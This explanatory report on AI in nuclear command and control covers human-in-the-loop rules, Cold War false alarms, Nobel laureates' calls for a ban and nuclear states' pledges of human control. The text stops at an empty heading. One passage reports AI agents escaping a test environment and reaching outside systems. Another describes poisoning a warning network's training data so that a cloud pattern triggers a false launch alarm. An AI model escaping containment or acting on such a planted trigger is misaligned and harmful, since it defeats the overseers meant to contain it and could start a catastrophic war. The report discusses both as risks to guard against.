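# Banning AI from nuclear weapons decisions: the international effort and what one state can do to lead it

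## How nuclear launches are decided and where AI could enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, sensors, computers and links that warn a state of attack, inform its leaders, and carry or block an order to launch nuclear weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of these weapons and commits its parties to pursue disarmament, recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other four are India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. As armed forces adopt more artificial intelligence (AI), governments, parliaments and Nobel laureates have proposed international rules to keep it out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The mildest proposal is a promise that a human will decide on any launch, and the strictest is a treaty barring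 AI from all of NC3.

Most of the public detail about NC3 concerns the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites some estimates that the American network has 250 ground, air and space systems. The Congressional Budget Office expects its upkeep and modernisation to cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a tension between two requirements, that an order from the president must always get through and that no weapon may ever go off without one.

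*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that other states make launch decisions differently and that outsiders can see little of how they do it. Russia, like the United States, runs a vast network under a single decision-maker. India and Pakistan give authority to bodies led by their prime ministers, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). The American sequence is therefore only one example, and a rule written around it could fit another country's system badly.

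### Two kinds of software

In this debate, "AI" refers to two different kinds of system. In a rule-based system, programmers write down the conditions in advance. For example, the system might raise an alert if the heat signature passes a certain level and the track matches a ballistic path. The same input gives the same output, and an engineer can trace why. A learned system learns its behaviour from examples. Its designers feed a neural network large amounts of data, and training adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the network recognises the patterns they want. A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a learned system trained on text. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, notes that people struggle to establish how a neural network reached an answer and cannot always reproduce it.

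*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that nuclear planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning they could predict and verify, and that missile early warning relies on rule-based programs. The paper counts those programs as AI. By that definition, AI has been part of nuclear systems for decades, but this history is not evidence for or against using neural networks in them.

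Machine-learning systems also have little to train on, because there have been few nuclear crises. Messmer warns that a system trained on other kinds of crisis could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one.

### From sensor to missile

Suppose Russia fires intercontinental ballistic missiles at the United States. American satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars then track the missiles in mid-flight from sites in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom (Cortino and Murphy). Software already filters the sensor data for signs of a launch and automatically raises an alert when a reading passes a preset threshold.

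Machine learning could separate threats from ordinary activity faster and help tell real warheads from decoys. It is much less clear whether any state relies on it for these tasks. Several nuclear-armed states have explored AI for early warning, but as of October 2025, Su and colleagues had found no direct link between AI and the warning networks that states were building to support a rapid launch.

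The next step, assessment, is working out whether the alert is real. The American system requires two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, before it reports an attack. This check, officially called "dual phenomenology" according to the Congressional Research Service, guards against a fault that affects only one type of sensor. Programs calculate where and when each missile will land and compare the tracks with intelligence databases, and human analysts verify the output.

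Here a learned system could combine more sources than analysts can handle by hand. One example is Pathfinder, a tool at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US–Canadian warning command. It merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Mishra and Reiner present it as a case of machine learning that improves the data reaching NORAD's early-warning staff, which is a more limited role than declaring that an attack is under way.

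The president then receives advice in an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders, who describe the attack and explain the options. A military aide always stays close to the president with a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds prepared war plans. If time allows, the president can ask Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, to draw up an alternative.

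Software that helps at this point is called decision support. It sorts or summarises information or recommends actions, and a person still makes the choice. Existing programs track the readiness of nuclear forces and display options with their likely consequences. A language model could also condense intelligence reports, answer a commander's questions or draft courses of action. Other machine-learning tools could continuously re-rank targets as new information arrives, a function Saltini and colleagues discuss as "adaptive targeting".

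In 2025 STRATCOM's commander, General Anthony Cotton, told Congress that STRATCOM would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". In the same testimony, which Mishra and Reiner reproduce, he mentioned opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear architecture, which suggests that much of the adoption still lay ahead.

A language model outside NC3 can also influence the advice, through the intelligence reports that inform that advice. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, citing the US Department of War, describes an AI-assisted report that wrongly flagged a Chinese vessel as carrying components related to nuclear weapons and nearly set off an American boarding operation. A defence specialist quoted in the article thought an analyst had used an ordinary chatbot. The outlet is a weak source and the case did not involve a launch decision,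 but a similar error could plausibly reach launch advice, and a rule that covered only NC3 equipment would not prevent this.

Then the president decides. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the president's sole authority to a policy the National Security Council first adopted in 1948. According to the Congressional Research Service, officers can advise the president, and may consult and seek changes if they doubt an order's legality, but neither they nor Congress can overrule it. To give the order, the president proves his identity to the Pentagon with codes from a card he carries, called the "biscuit". No machine has a part in the choice. A machine-learning system could in principle make it, and this is the one use that nearly every proposal would forbid.

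Once a human has decided to launch, pre-programmed software can quickly compose the authenticated message that goes to missile silos, bombers and submarines. The message travels by land line, satellite, relay aircraft and very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater to a limited depth. If an enemy were jamming or destroying this network, AI could find working routes through it faster than any operator could. Saltini and colleagues expect a new US Navy data link to use AI, though they concede that the manufacturer doesn't mention it.

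In the last step, execution, American crews receive the authorisation through the chain of command and launch the weapons. Congress declared in a 2024 defence law that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. Machine learning can help with maintenance by predicting when equipment will fail. Mishra and Reiner list such maintenance, along with translation and operator training, among the supporting jobs that narrow AI tools already do.

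### How much is secret

Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that much of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) remains classified and that their account relies on open sources. They judge it "highly likely" that the integration of advanced AI has already begun. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI arranged for cleared researchers at three American nuclear weapons laboratories to test its reasoning models, and that Anthropic let the US government evaluate one of its Claude models in a classified nuclear setting. Both arrangements were for testing models, and neither puts one into a warning or launch system.

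By September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* stated without qualification that AI was being integrated into these systems. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, was more guarded in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He called the way each country's military is adopting AI "a well-kept secret". The public record supports the fairly narrow conclusion that the United States intends to use AI in NC3 and has at least one machine-learning tool near the warning chain. None of these accounts identifies a language model inside it, but given the secrecy, that is weak evidence either way.

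### The minutes available

A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States. One from a submarine near the American coast might take half that. These times matter most under launch on warning, a posture in which a country fires after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. It is meant to save weapons in fixed silos, and the command system, from destruction on the ground.

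Under that posture, every step from detection to launch has to fit inside the missile's flight time. Detection, assessment and the mechanics of launching take up much of that time. The president would have under 10 minutes to absorb the warning and decide, according to some estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and later a disarmament specialist at Princeton, told The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have 10 minutes at most. A submarine attack would leave less time.

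American officials often prefer the term "launch under attack" for this option. Su and colleagues think the term is misleading because the missiles would leave before any enemy warhead had exploded. Rivals that are closer together can have far less time to decide. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the May 2025 conflict with India, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

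A president does not always have to decide within ten minutes. Bombers can take off early, submarines at sea might survive a first strike, and the president can choose to wait. IDA, a research institute that works for the US Defense Department, says a president might have minutes, hours or days to decide, depending on the circumstances, but that waiting could sometimes leave the country in a worse position.

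AI could speed up analysis and give a leader longer to think, as Messmer argues. It could also raise, with high confidence, a false alarm that nobody has time to challenge. Warning systems have produced false alarms before.

### In, on and out of the loop

Governments usually describe human control with an engineering metaphor, the control loop. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* takes its definition from a 2012 US Defense Department policy on weapons.

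With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the system can take it. Under the American launch procedure, for example, the missiles stay in their silos until the president has chosen an option and proved his identity. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person watching can stop it. An example would be software that started a launch countdown whenever two types of sensor confirmed an attack, and fired unless an officer cancelled in time. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. An example would be a machine that launched a retaliatory strike if its sensors indicated an attack and the leadership had fallen silent. Discussions of such a machine usually mention Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system.

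These labels apply to a single action, not a whole network. In the American system, a human is in the loop for the launch order, but early-warning software raises alerts without human approval and officers then review them, which is closer to being on the loop. A government can therefore truthfully say that it keeps a human in the loop while automated systems supply most of what that person knows. Whether the person would catch a machine's mistake is a separate question. States also haven't settled what the labels cover, and according to the Arms Control Association, there are no agreed definitions or limits on how AI tools might be used in nuclear operations.

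### The full ban and the launch-only rule

Possible rules range from a full ban to a launch-only rule. A full ban would allow no AI anywhere in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A launch-only rule would require that a human make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but would allow AI elsewhere in the system.

In the imagined Russian attack, the launch-only rule would allow a neural network to classify the launch, merge the radar tracks and rank the president's options, as long as the president made the choice. The full ban would prohibit all of these uses, as well as a program that only predicted when a relay aircraft's radio needed repair. If "AI" included rule-based software, the full ban would also outlaw the existing early-warning system, so anyone drafting such a ban has to say which kind of software it covers.

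Most proposals lie between these two. They differ in which steps and kinds of software they cover, and in whether they prohibit a use or only require a person to supervise it. Since 2022, for example, the United States has promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This goes further than the launch-only rule because it covers warning and advice before the decision and transmission of the order after it, but it doesn't prohibit any particular use of AI at those steps. A stricter version might bar machine-learning systems from attack assessment but still allow them in maintenance.

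### What kind of commitment

How firmly a commitment binds a government depends on its form. A national statement, in which a government announces its own policy, can be quick and precise, but a successor can usually withdraw it just as quickly. There are exceptions, such as France's public statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that these were binding because France had shown that it intended to be bound. A national law is harder to undo, but it governs only the state that passes it.

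A political declaration is a text that several governments endorse without making it legally binding. A government that breaks one faces diplomatic but not legal consequences. Even when governments make the same statement, it can be unclear whether they have made an agreement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the statement appeared in each side's account of the meeting, but Vaddi told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement.

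UN General Assembly resolutions on nuclear weapons are recommendations and do not bind even the states that vote for them. States vote on them first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. The votes put states' positions on record, and a resolution can lead to treaty negotiations. The Assembly convened the negotiations that produced the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans the weapons outright.

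Only a treaty is designed to create legal duties, which usually take effect after national ratification, and it can also provide for inspections or other ways to check compliance. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the TPNW. On AI, Cortino and Murphy find no legal framework that requires nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop.

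## The case for banning AI from nuclear command

Campaigners for a binding rule argue from the risk of catastrophe. Their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody could undo a nuclear war.
2. AI inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would add new ways for one to start.
3. The benefits of AI there do not justify the added danger.
4. States will go on copying one another unless a rule binds all of them.

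### A mistake nobody could correct

Engineers usually make a new technology safer by studying its failures, as air-crash investigators do. Waiting for failures is too dangerous with nuclear launch systems, because the first serious one could start a nuclear war. *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War*, issued in Chicago in 2025, described nuclear war as the only challenge that "could end civilization in an afternoon". Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, wrote in Project Syndicate in 2023 that even a regional nuclear war would kill hundreds of thousands of people directly, and that the resulting change in climate would threaten billions with starvation.

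Because a nuclear war could kill so many people, even a very small change in its probability matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a nuclear war would kill one billion people and that AI raised the chance of one by 1 in 100,000 each year. The expected toll would be 1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000, or 10,000 deaths a year. But if AI lowered the chance by the same amount, banning it would lead to 10,000 more expected deaths a year.

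The scale of the disaster is therefore a reason to be very careful about AI in NC3, but it isn't enough to justify a ban. Supporters of a ban also have to show that AI would add more danger than it removed.

### How AI could help start a war

*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a speech by the director of the Arms Control Association to an assembly of Nobel laureates at the Vatican, lists the main ways this could happen.

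The most direct risk is a false warning. A neural network that classifies heat signatures could mistake something harmless for a missile, especially if its training data contained nothing similar. A language model could also invent evidence, because these models sometimes produce fluent statements with no basis in their source material. An invented report that Russian bombers were dispersing would read the same as a true one.

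Kimball also quoted Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Shanahan warned in 2025 that software which merges many sources into one picture may give leaders "false confidence" in that picture. He thought language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Language models have improved considerably since then and may no longer be as brittle. But there have been few nuclear crises to train a model on, as Messmer pointed out, which also leaves few to test one against. A developer could measure how often a model misreads ordinary satellite data, but not how often it would fail in a real crisis.

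The claim that AI would shorten decision time is harder to assess. Parke argued that it would do so even if armed forces used it only in sensors and targeting. But a missile takes the same half-hour to arrive whatever software tracks it, so faster analysis should leave a president more time to think. Her argument makes most sense for a long crisis in which both sides use AI. If each side can find targets and move its forces faster, each has less time to understand what the other is doing before the situation changes again.

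Kimball worries that this faster pace would weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of the launch decision. In his Arms Control Association editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he added that commanders under pressure might receive a list of options written by algorithms that leaves out the more creative ones. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes, and they took days to settle on a naval blockade. Whether AI would leave leaders less time for that kind of discussion depends on how armed forces use the minutes it saves, and there is no evidence yet from a real nuclear crisis.

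Opaque reasoning would make other errors harder to catch, though it would not start a war on its own. Parke noted that people may struggle to tell whether a neural network is malfunctioning or someone has tampered with it. An officer with five minutes to decide can't inspect millions of internal numbers and has to trust or distrust the output as a whole. Kimball expects stressed officials to trust the output too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should count against it.

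Hackers are another danger, since every new program and data link gives them another way in. Learned systems, unlike rule-based software, are also vulnerable to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples they learn from. An attacker might add altered satellite images to the training data so that a certain cloud pattern carries the label "launch". The finished network could pass its tests and then raise a false alarm whenever that pattern appeared. A terrorist group might want that false alarm, but a hostile government would more likely want the network to miss a real launch, since it would gain nothing by provoking an attack on itself.

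The Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command networks, according to Kimball. An intruder who attacked only the conventional part could then appear to be trying to disable the nuclear part.

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin argued that the breach showed that assurances about how a model will behave are not enough, and that militaries need several layers of barriers between AI tools and anything those tools are not authorized to access. He did not think it proved that a language model could break into nuclear command. Keeping AI out of NC3 would remove the danger from a state's own AI tools, but an enemy could still use AI to attack the network from outside.

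A government may also fear its rival's AI more than its own. Nuclear deterrence depends on some weapons surviving a first strike, and missile submarines survive by hiding. If AI could pick out the faint traces of a submarine from huge amounts of sensor data, the submarine's owner might decide to use its weapons early rather than lose them. Parke and Kimball describe this pressure, and Kimball adds that a government might respond by building more weapons. A government that wrongly believed its submarines could be tracked would face the same pressure.

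This danger is serious but a poor argument for a ban limited to NC3. Intelligence agencies and anti-submarine forces do most of the searching, and a full ban on AI in NC3 would not affect most of their work.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Warning systems produced dangerous false alarms long before anyone considered adding neural networks to them. Three Cold War cases come up often in this debate.

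On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Data from a test scenario designed to look realistic had got into the live warning computer. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Meanwhile, officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly. None had detected a missile, and within minutes the officers concluded that the alarm was false.

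Early on 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, then, seconds later, many more. The cause was a faulty 46-cent computer chip in equipment that NORAD used to send messages to other command posts. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages with the number of incoming missiles set to zero, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines while duty officers checked with NORAD, whose sensors showed no attack. The officers also doubted the warning because the numbers kept changing erratically and differed between command posts. The fault recurred three days later, while engineers were trying to find it.

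The Soviet case occurred on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported one missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

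Petrov reported a false alarm to his superiors. He later said in interviews that he had expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. He also didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Operators who checked the satellite's images could not see a missile plume. Ground radars had detected nothing either, but this was weak evidence, since real missiles would not yet have come over the horizon. Petrov said afterwards that he had put the odds that the alarm was false at about even.

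Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and if he had reported an attack, the leaders above him could have waited for the radars to confirm it. Parke's claim that such a report would "surely" have triggered retaliation is therefore too strong. But by reporting a false alarm, Petrov spared those leaders a decision that they would have had to make within minutes, at a very tense time.

None of these systems used machine learning, so the three cases can't show how often a neural network would raise a false alarm or whether it would do worse than older software. It might have done better. A system that accounted for the sun's position might have rejected the reflections of 1983, and a simple consistency check could have caught the nonsensical numbers of 1980. The cases don't show that people are reliable either. Petrov himself described his correct decision as close to a guess. Since none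 of the three alarms led to war, they are also poor evidence of how often people would catch such an error in future.

These cases show that warning systems can fail in ways their designers did not expect. In the two American cases, in 1979 and 1980, the satellites and radars were working properly, and the faults lay in the computers and communications behind them. The American two-sensor rule is aimed at a different kind of fault. People caught the errors by bypassing the faulty equipment and checking the original sensor readings.

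AI tools that merge data from many sources would sit in the same part of the system, between the sensors and the people who read the display. If officers relied on the merged picture and could no longer quickly check each source, they would lose the protection that worked in 1979 and 1980. Older data-fusion software could create the same problem, so the risk is at least as good a reason to require that officers can always check the original readings as it is to ban AI.

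Parke asked whether Petrov would have made the same decision if AI had been involved. Nobody can know, but Petrov based his decision partly on knowing that the equipment was new and flawed. An officer whose AI system had been right for twenty years would have less reason to doubt it.

### Whether the benefits justify the risk

Supporters of AI in NC3 expect faster and more accurate warning. Advocates of a ban can accept that some of these benefits are real and still think them unnecessary. Kimball argues that every nuclear-armed state already has more than enough weapons to deter an attack. Governments could also give leaders more time without AI by taking missiles off high alert or improving the hotlines between capitals, both of which Gryazin recommends for this reason. They could also give up launch on warning, so that a president would not have to fire before the enemy's missiles landed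 and would have little need for software that saved two minutes.

This is a good argument if governments are willing to change their launch postures. But Russia and the United States have kept missiles ready for rapid launch for decades, even after the Cold War ended. If they won't change, the realistic alternative to AI is the existing warning system, which has a history of false alarms.

Another argument is that developers should have to prove AI safe before anyone uses it. Nobel Peace laureates who met in Rome in December 2026 took this position and added that nobody can currently provide such proof, according to ANSA's *La dichiarazione dei Nobel per la Pace, 'stop all'Ia senza regole'*. Proof is especially hard to provide for nuclear warning systems, because engineers can simulate an attack but can't test a system on a real one.

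Both arguments are stronger for some uses of AI than for others. A program that predicts when a relay aircraft's radio will fail can't raise a false alarm of an attack, and a mechanic can check its advice. The risk argument is therefore much stronger for warning, assessment and targeting than for maintenance. Kimball's proposals roughly follow this pattern. He would keep AI-assisted warning systems physically disconnected from launch authority and would not let AI-assisted software choose nuclear targets, but he does not propose to remove AI from everything else in NC3.

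### Why a shared rule

Advocates of an international rule argue that competition makes it difficult for a government to forgo AI in NC3 on its own, even if it considers the technology dangerous. Suppose that the United States and Russia would both prefer that neither used AI in NC3 rather than both, but that each most fears being the only one without it. Each then has a reason to adopt AI whatever it expects the other to do, so both adopt it even though both would have preferred that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that both sides trusted would let each hold back without falling behind the other.

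There are signs of such a competition. Kimball says the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to their command systems, and that the Pentagon calls the goal "decision advantage". In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission. A year earlier, his predecessor had still spoken of adopting them mainly as an opportunity. Kimball considers national policies and executive orders inadequate because governments can change them easily.

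However, the dilemma arises only where AI gives its user an advantage, or seems to. If an AI warning system were plainly unreliable, the United States would be safer without one even if Russia had one, so it would have reason to forgo the system even without a treaty.

There is still a case for a shared rule, because one country's false alarm can kill people in another. An unreliable Russian warning system endangers Americans, whatever software the United States uses. Most of the people who might starve after a nuclear war live in countries that have no nuclear weapons and no say in how other countries control theirs. A government that considers only the risk to its own citizens will therefore tend to accept more danger than the rest of the world would choose. This is the strongest reason for non-nuclear states to seek a role in writing the rules.

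### What the Nobel laureates asked for

In July 2026 more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists, religious leaders and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met for three days at Castel Gandolfo, the popes' traditional summer residence. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that the meeting followed an encyclical on AI by Pope Leo XIV and the laureates' meeting in Chicago a year earlier, which had asked states to talk more about the military implications of AI. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that over a dozen laureates signed a declaration at a ceremony in Rome on 16 July. The signatories included Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and the Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege.

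The declaration has circulated under several titles, so it can look like more than one document. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) is the same declaration that news reports call the Rome Declaration. British Pugwash, a scientists' group, combined the two names when it published the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026). Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* (2026) quotes the same text under a third, much longer title. The published versions differ slightly in wording but make the same demands on nuclear AI.

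The signatories began with a launch-only rule that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. They then asked for a treaty that would keep "meaningful human control" by preventing the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems.

The laureates' wording would allow any integration that was not reckless, so it falls short of the full ban that a House of Lords committee in Britain has called for. They did not define "reckless", so a government could argue that its own AI warning system was carefully tested and therefore permitted. The laureates also asked nuclear states to carry out fail-safe reviews, which check whether existing safeguards against unauthorised or mistaken use still work. Gryazin values these reviews because states could repeat them as AI enters their systems, which again assumes that some AI will be there.

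The laureates' warning about AI was more severe than the measures they proposed. They wrote in the preamble that AI in nuclear systems "leaves little time for, or even replaces, human judgement in a crisis". Anyone who believes this of every use of AI in NC3 has good reason to support banning them all. The signatories also asked states to move away from launch on warning and to negotiate the elimination of nuclear weapons. Both steps would reduce the danger of a false alarm, whether or not AI caused it.

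The Nobel Peace laureates who met in Rome that December went further. *L'IA corre troppo* (Fera, 2026) reports that they adopted their declaration by acclamation. This declaration was separate from the July one, although the two campaigns overlapped. Ira Helfand of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War read out the December declaration, and his organisation had helped initiate the July assembly (Peace and Health Blog, *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons*, 2026).

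The December laureates asked for a binding ban on any further integration of AI into nuclear command and control. They accepted that existing integration might be impossible to reverse, so their proposal amounts to a freeze. It is stricter than a treaty against "reckless" integration, because even a carefully tested new system would break it, but weaker than a full ban, because existing systems could stay. A freeze would be difficult in practice because outsiders don't know what the nuclear-armed states have already installed. The laureates also said that human control was not enough, because people are fallible and nuclear weapons threaten humanity with or without AI.

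## The nuclear powers' promise to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, or at least endorsed the principle. None of the seven has promised to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Most of their statements promise human control only over the decision to launch, or are vaguer than that, though the United States, Britain and France have gone somewhat further.

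### The case for protecting the launch decision

Americans have explained the reasoning in the most detail. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official who worked on nuclear arms control, told ChinaTalk that people sometimes misstate this as "no AI in NC3", an idea he called "profoundly wrong". He thinks that the United States needs AI throughout NC3 because it will greatly improve early warning, and that only the decision to use the weapons has to stay with the president.

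The launch decision differs from earlier steps because nobody can call back a ballistic missile. If a neural network mistakes a reflection for a missile, an analyst can still check the radar and the president can still choose to wait. Requiring a person to approve the launch gives that person a last chance to catch any earlier mistake, whether it came from AI, older software or another human. How much this protects anyone depends on whether that person could recognise the mistake in a few minutes.

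A human decision also leaves someone answerable for the result, so a government that has promised to keep humans in control can't later blame its software for starting a war. In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force.

The second advantage is that AI stays available for other work. In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the 2025 defence law, the U.S. Congress wrote that AI could help secure early-warning networks and strategic communications. It also expected AI to make planning more efficient, which could reduce collateral damage, and to improve the computer models that show how warheads would perform. A full ban on AI in NC3 would rule out the security and planning uses, and possibly warhead modelling, although that happens in laboratories outside NC3. If AI does make warnings more reliable, a launch-only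 rule could be safer than a full ban as well as more convenient.

A promise that humans will decide also requires a government to reveal very little. To show that it had kept AI out of all of NC3, a government would have to disclose which programs process its satellite data and route its messages, and an enemy could use that information to plan an attack. This matters most to secretive states. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that China and India have released little official information about their NC3, while the United States has published a great deal, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *E-newsletter of the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks* (2026). But because the promise reveals so little, outsiders can't tell whether a government is keeping it.

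A leader who expects a first strike to kill him and cut off his forces has a reason to want a system that retaliates without him, even if no leader would want one in peacetime. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in response to that fear. The promise could discourage a government from building a fully automatic version, because breaking a public commitment to human control would have at least some diplomatic consequences.

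### What each government has said

Britain made the first of these promises in its June 2022 defence AI strategy. The following month it joined France and the United States in a paper for the 2022 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022). The Arms Control Association collected most of the other statements in July 2026, using unofficial machine translations of the Russian ones.

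| State | Date | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons", "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems" | Control of the weapons; assumes that AI may be used in strategic systems |
| United States, United Kingdom, France | July 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Critical steps before and after the decision, which leaders are assumed to make |
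| United States | October 2022 (posture review) | a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | The same steps, for decisions to start or to end nuclear use |
| United States, China | November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision only |
| United States | December 2024 (section 1638) | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | Carrying out an order, checking that it is genuine, and the working of the weapons |
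| Russia | December 2024 | human control of weapons that use AI is "an important constraint" | Military AI in general |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision only |
| China | November 2025 | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility"; "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons systems in general |
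| India | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions about nuclear weapons, perhaps including more than launch |
| Russia | 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | The whole field, with no step named |
| United States | May 2026 | a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Steps before and after the decision |
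| Israel, North Korea | – | None in the Arms Control Association's survey | – |

The most important difference is the word "informing", which extends the three Western governments' promise to at least the critical parts of warning. China, India and Pakistan have made no such promise in their own statements. But the Western governments did not define "critical", so each can decide for itself which steps count. They also did not say how much a person has to do, so an analyst would be "involved" whether they spent an hour checking a report or ten seconds glancing at it.

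France, the United Kingdom and the United States did not mention AI in their joint paper. Their sentence on human control applies to any kind of automation, so they did not need to define AI. They introduced the sentence with the words "Consistent with long-standing policy", so they were describing something they believed they already did. In the same list, they promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". That promise may be harder to keep, because a president could have only a few minutes to decide.

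Russia's 2026 statement is vaguer. It describes what Russia says it already does and adds that the top military and political leadership exercises strict oversight. It does not say that a human will make every launch decision, and its phrase "decisive role" could allow a good deal of automation.

Russia has also objected to using "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define the phrase. Pakistan uses it, and the Nobel laureates based their proposed treaty on it. The objection is reasonable, since governments could sign the same text and interpret it differently. But the Arms Control Association (2026) reported that Russia's representative opposed any binding measure during talks on military AI in Geneva in 2026, so a better definition would probably not have won Russia's support.

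China's 2025 wording comes from a white paper on arms control, in which the government also wrote that it was improving its "strategic early warning, command and control", according to the Arms Control Association. These statements are consistent if the promise covers only the decision to launch, because China could then add AI to every part of its warning system and still keep its promise, as long as a person made that decision.

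Section 1638 is the only one of these commitments that a legislature has passed. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, an announcement by an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, called it the first American policy on AI in NC3, although the posture review was two years older. The announcement also claimed that the provision "ensures" human judgement over critical decisions, which is too strong, because Congress stated a policy but created no penalty, inspection or duty to report. The section also protects human actions in carrying out the president's decision, and assumes that the president will make that decision. It mentions warning and advice only as areas where AI could help, with a general caution that AI must not make critical systems easier to compromise.

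Pakistan's statement is more an endorsement than a promise. In it, Pakistan noted that "some states" had committed themselves to human control, supported the principle and urged "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. The NPT's definition of that term excludes Pakistan, though Pakistan may not have meant it that way. At a summit in South Korea in 2024, Pakistan also endorsed the stronger Western wording.

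Israel has never officially acknowledged that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise how it will control them. North Korea's position is more worrying. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un sole command, but it also provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law leaves unclear whether officers or a machine would launch that strike. Officers would be following orders Kim had given in advance, which would satisfy some definitions of human control. If a machine would launch it, North Korea would be planning for the kind of automated launch that the other states have promised to avoid.

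### How one sentence reached Beijing

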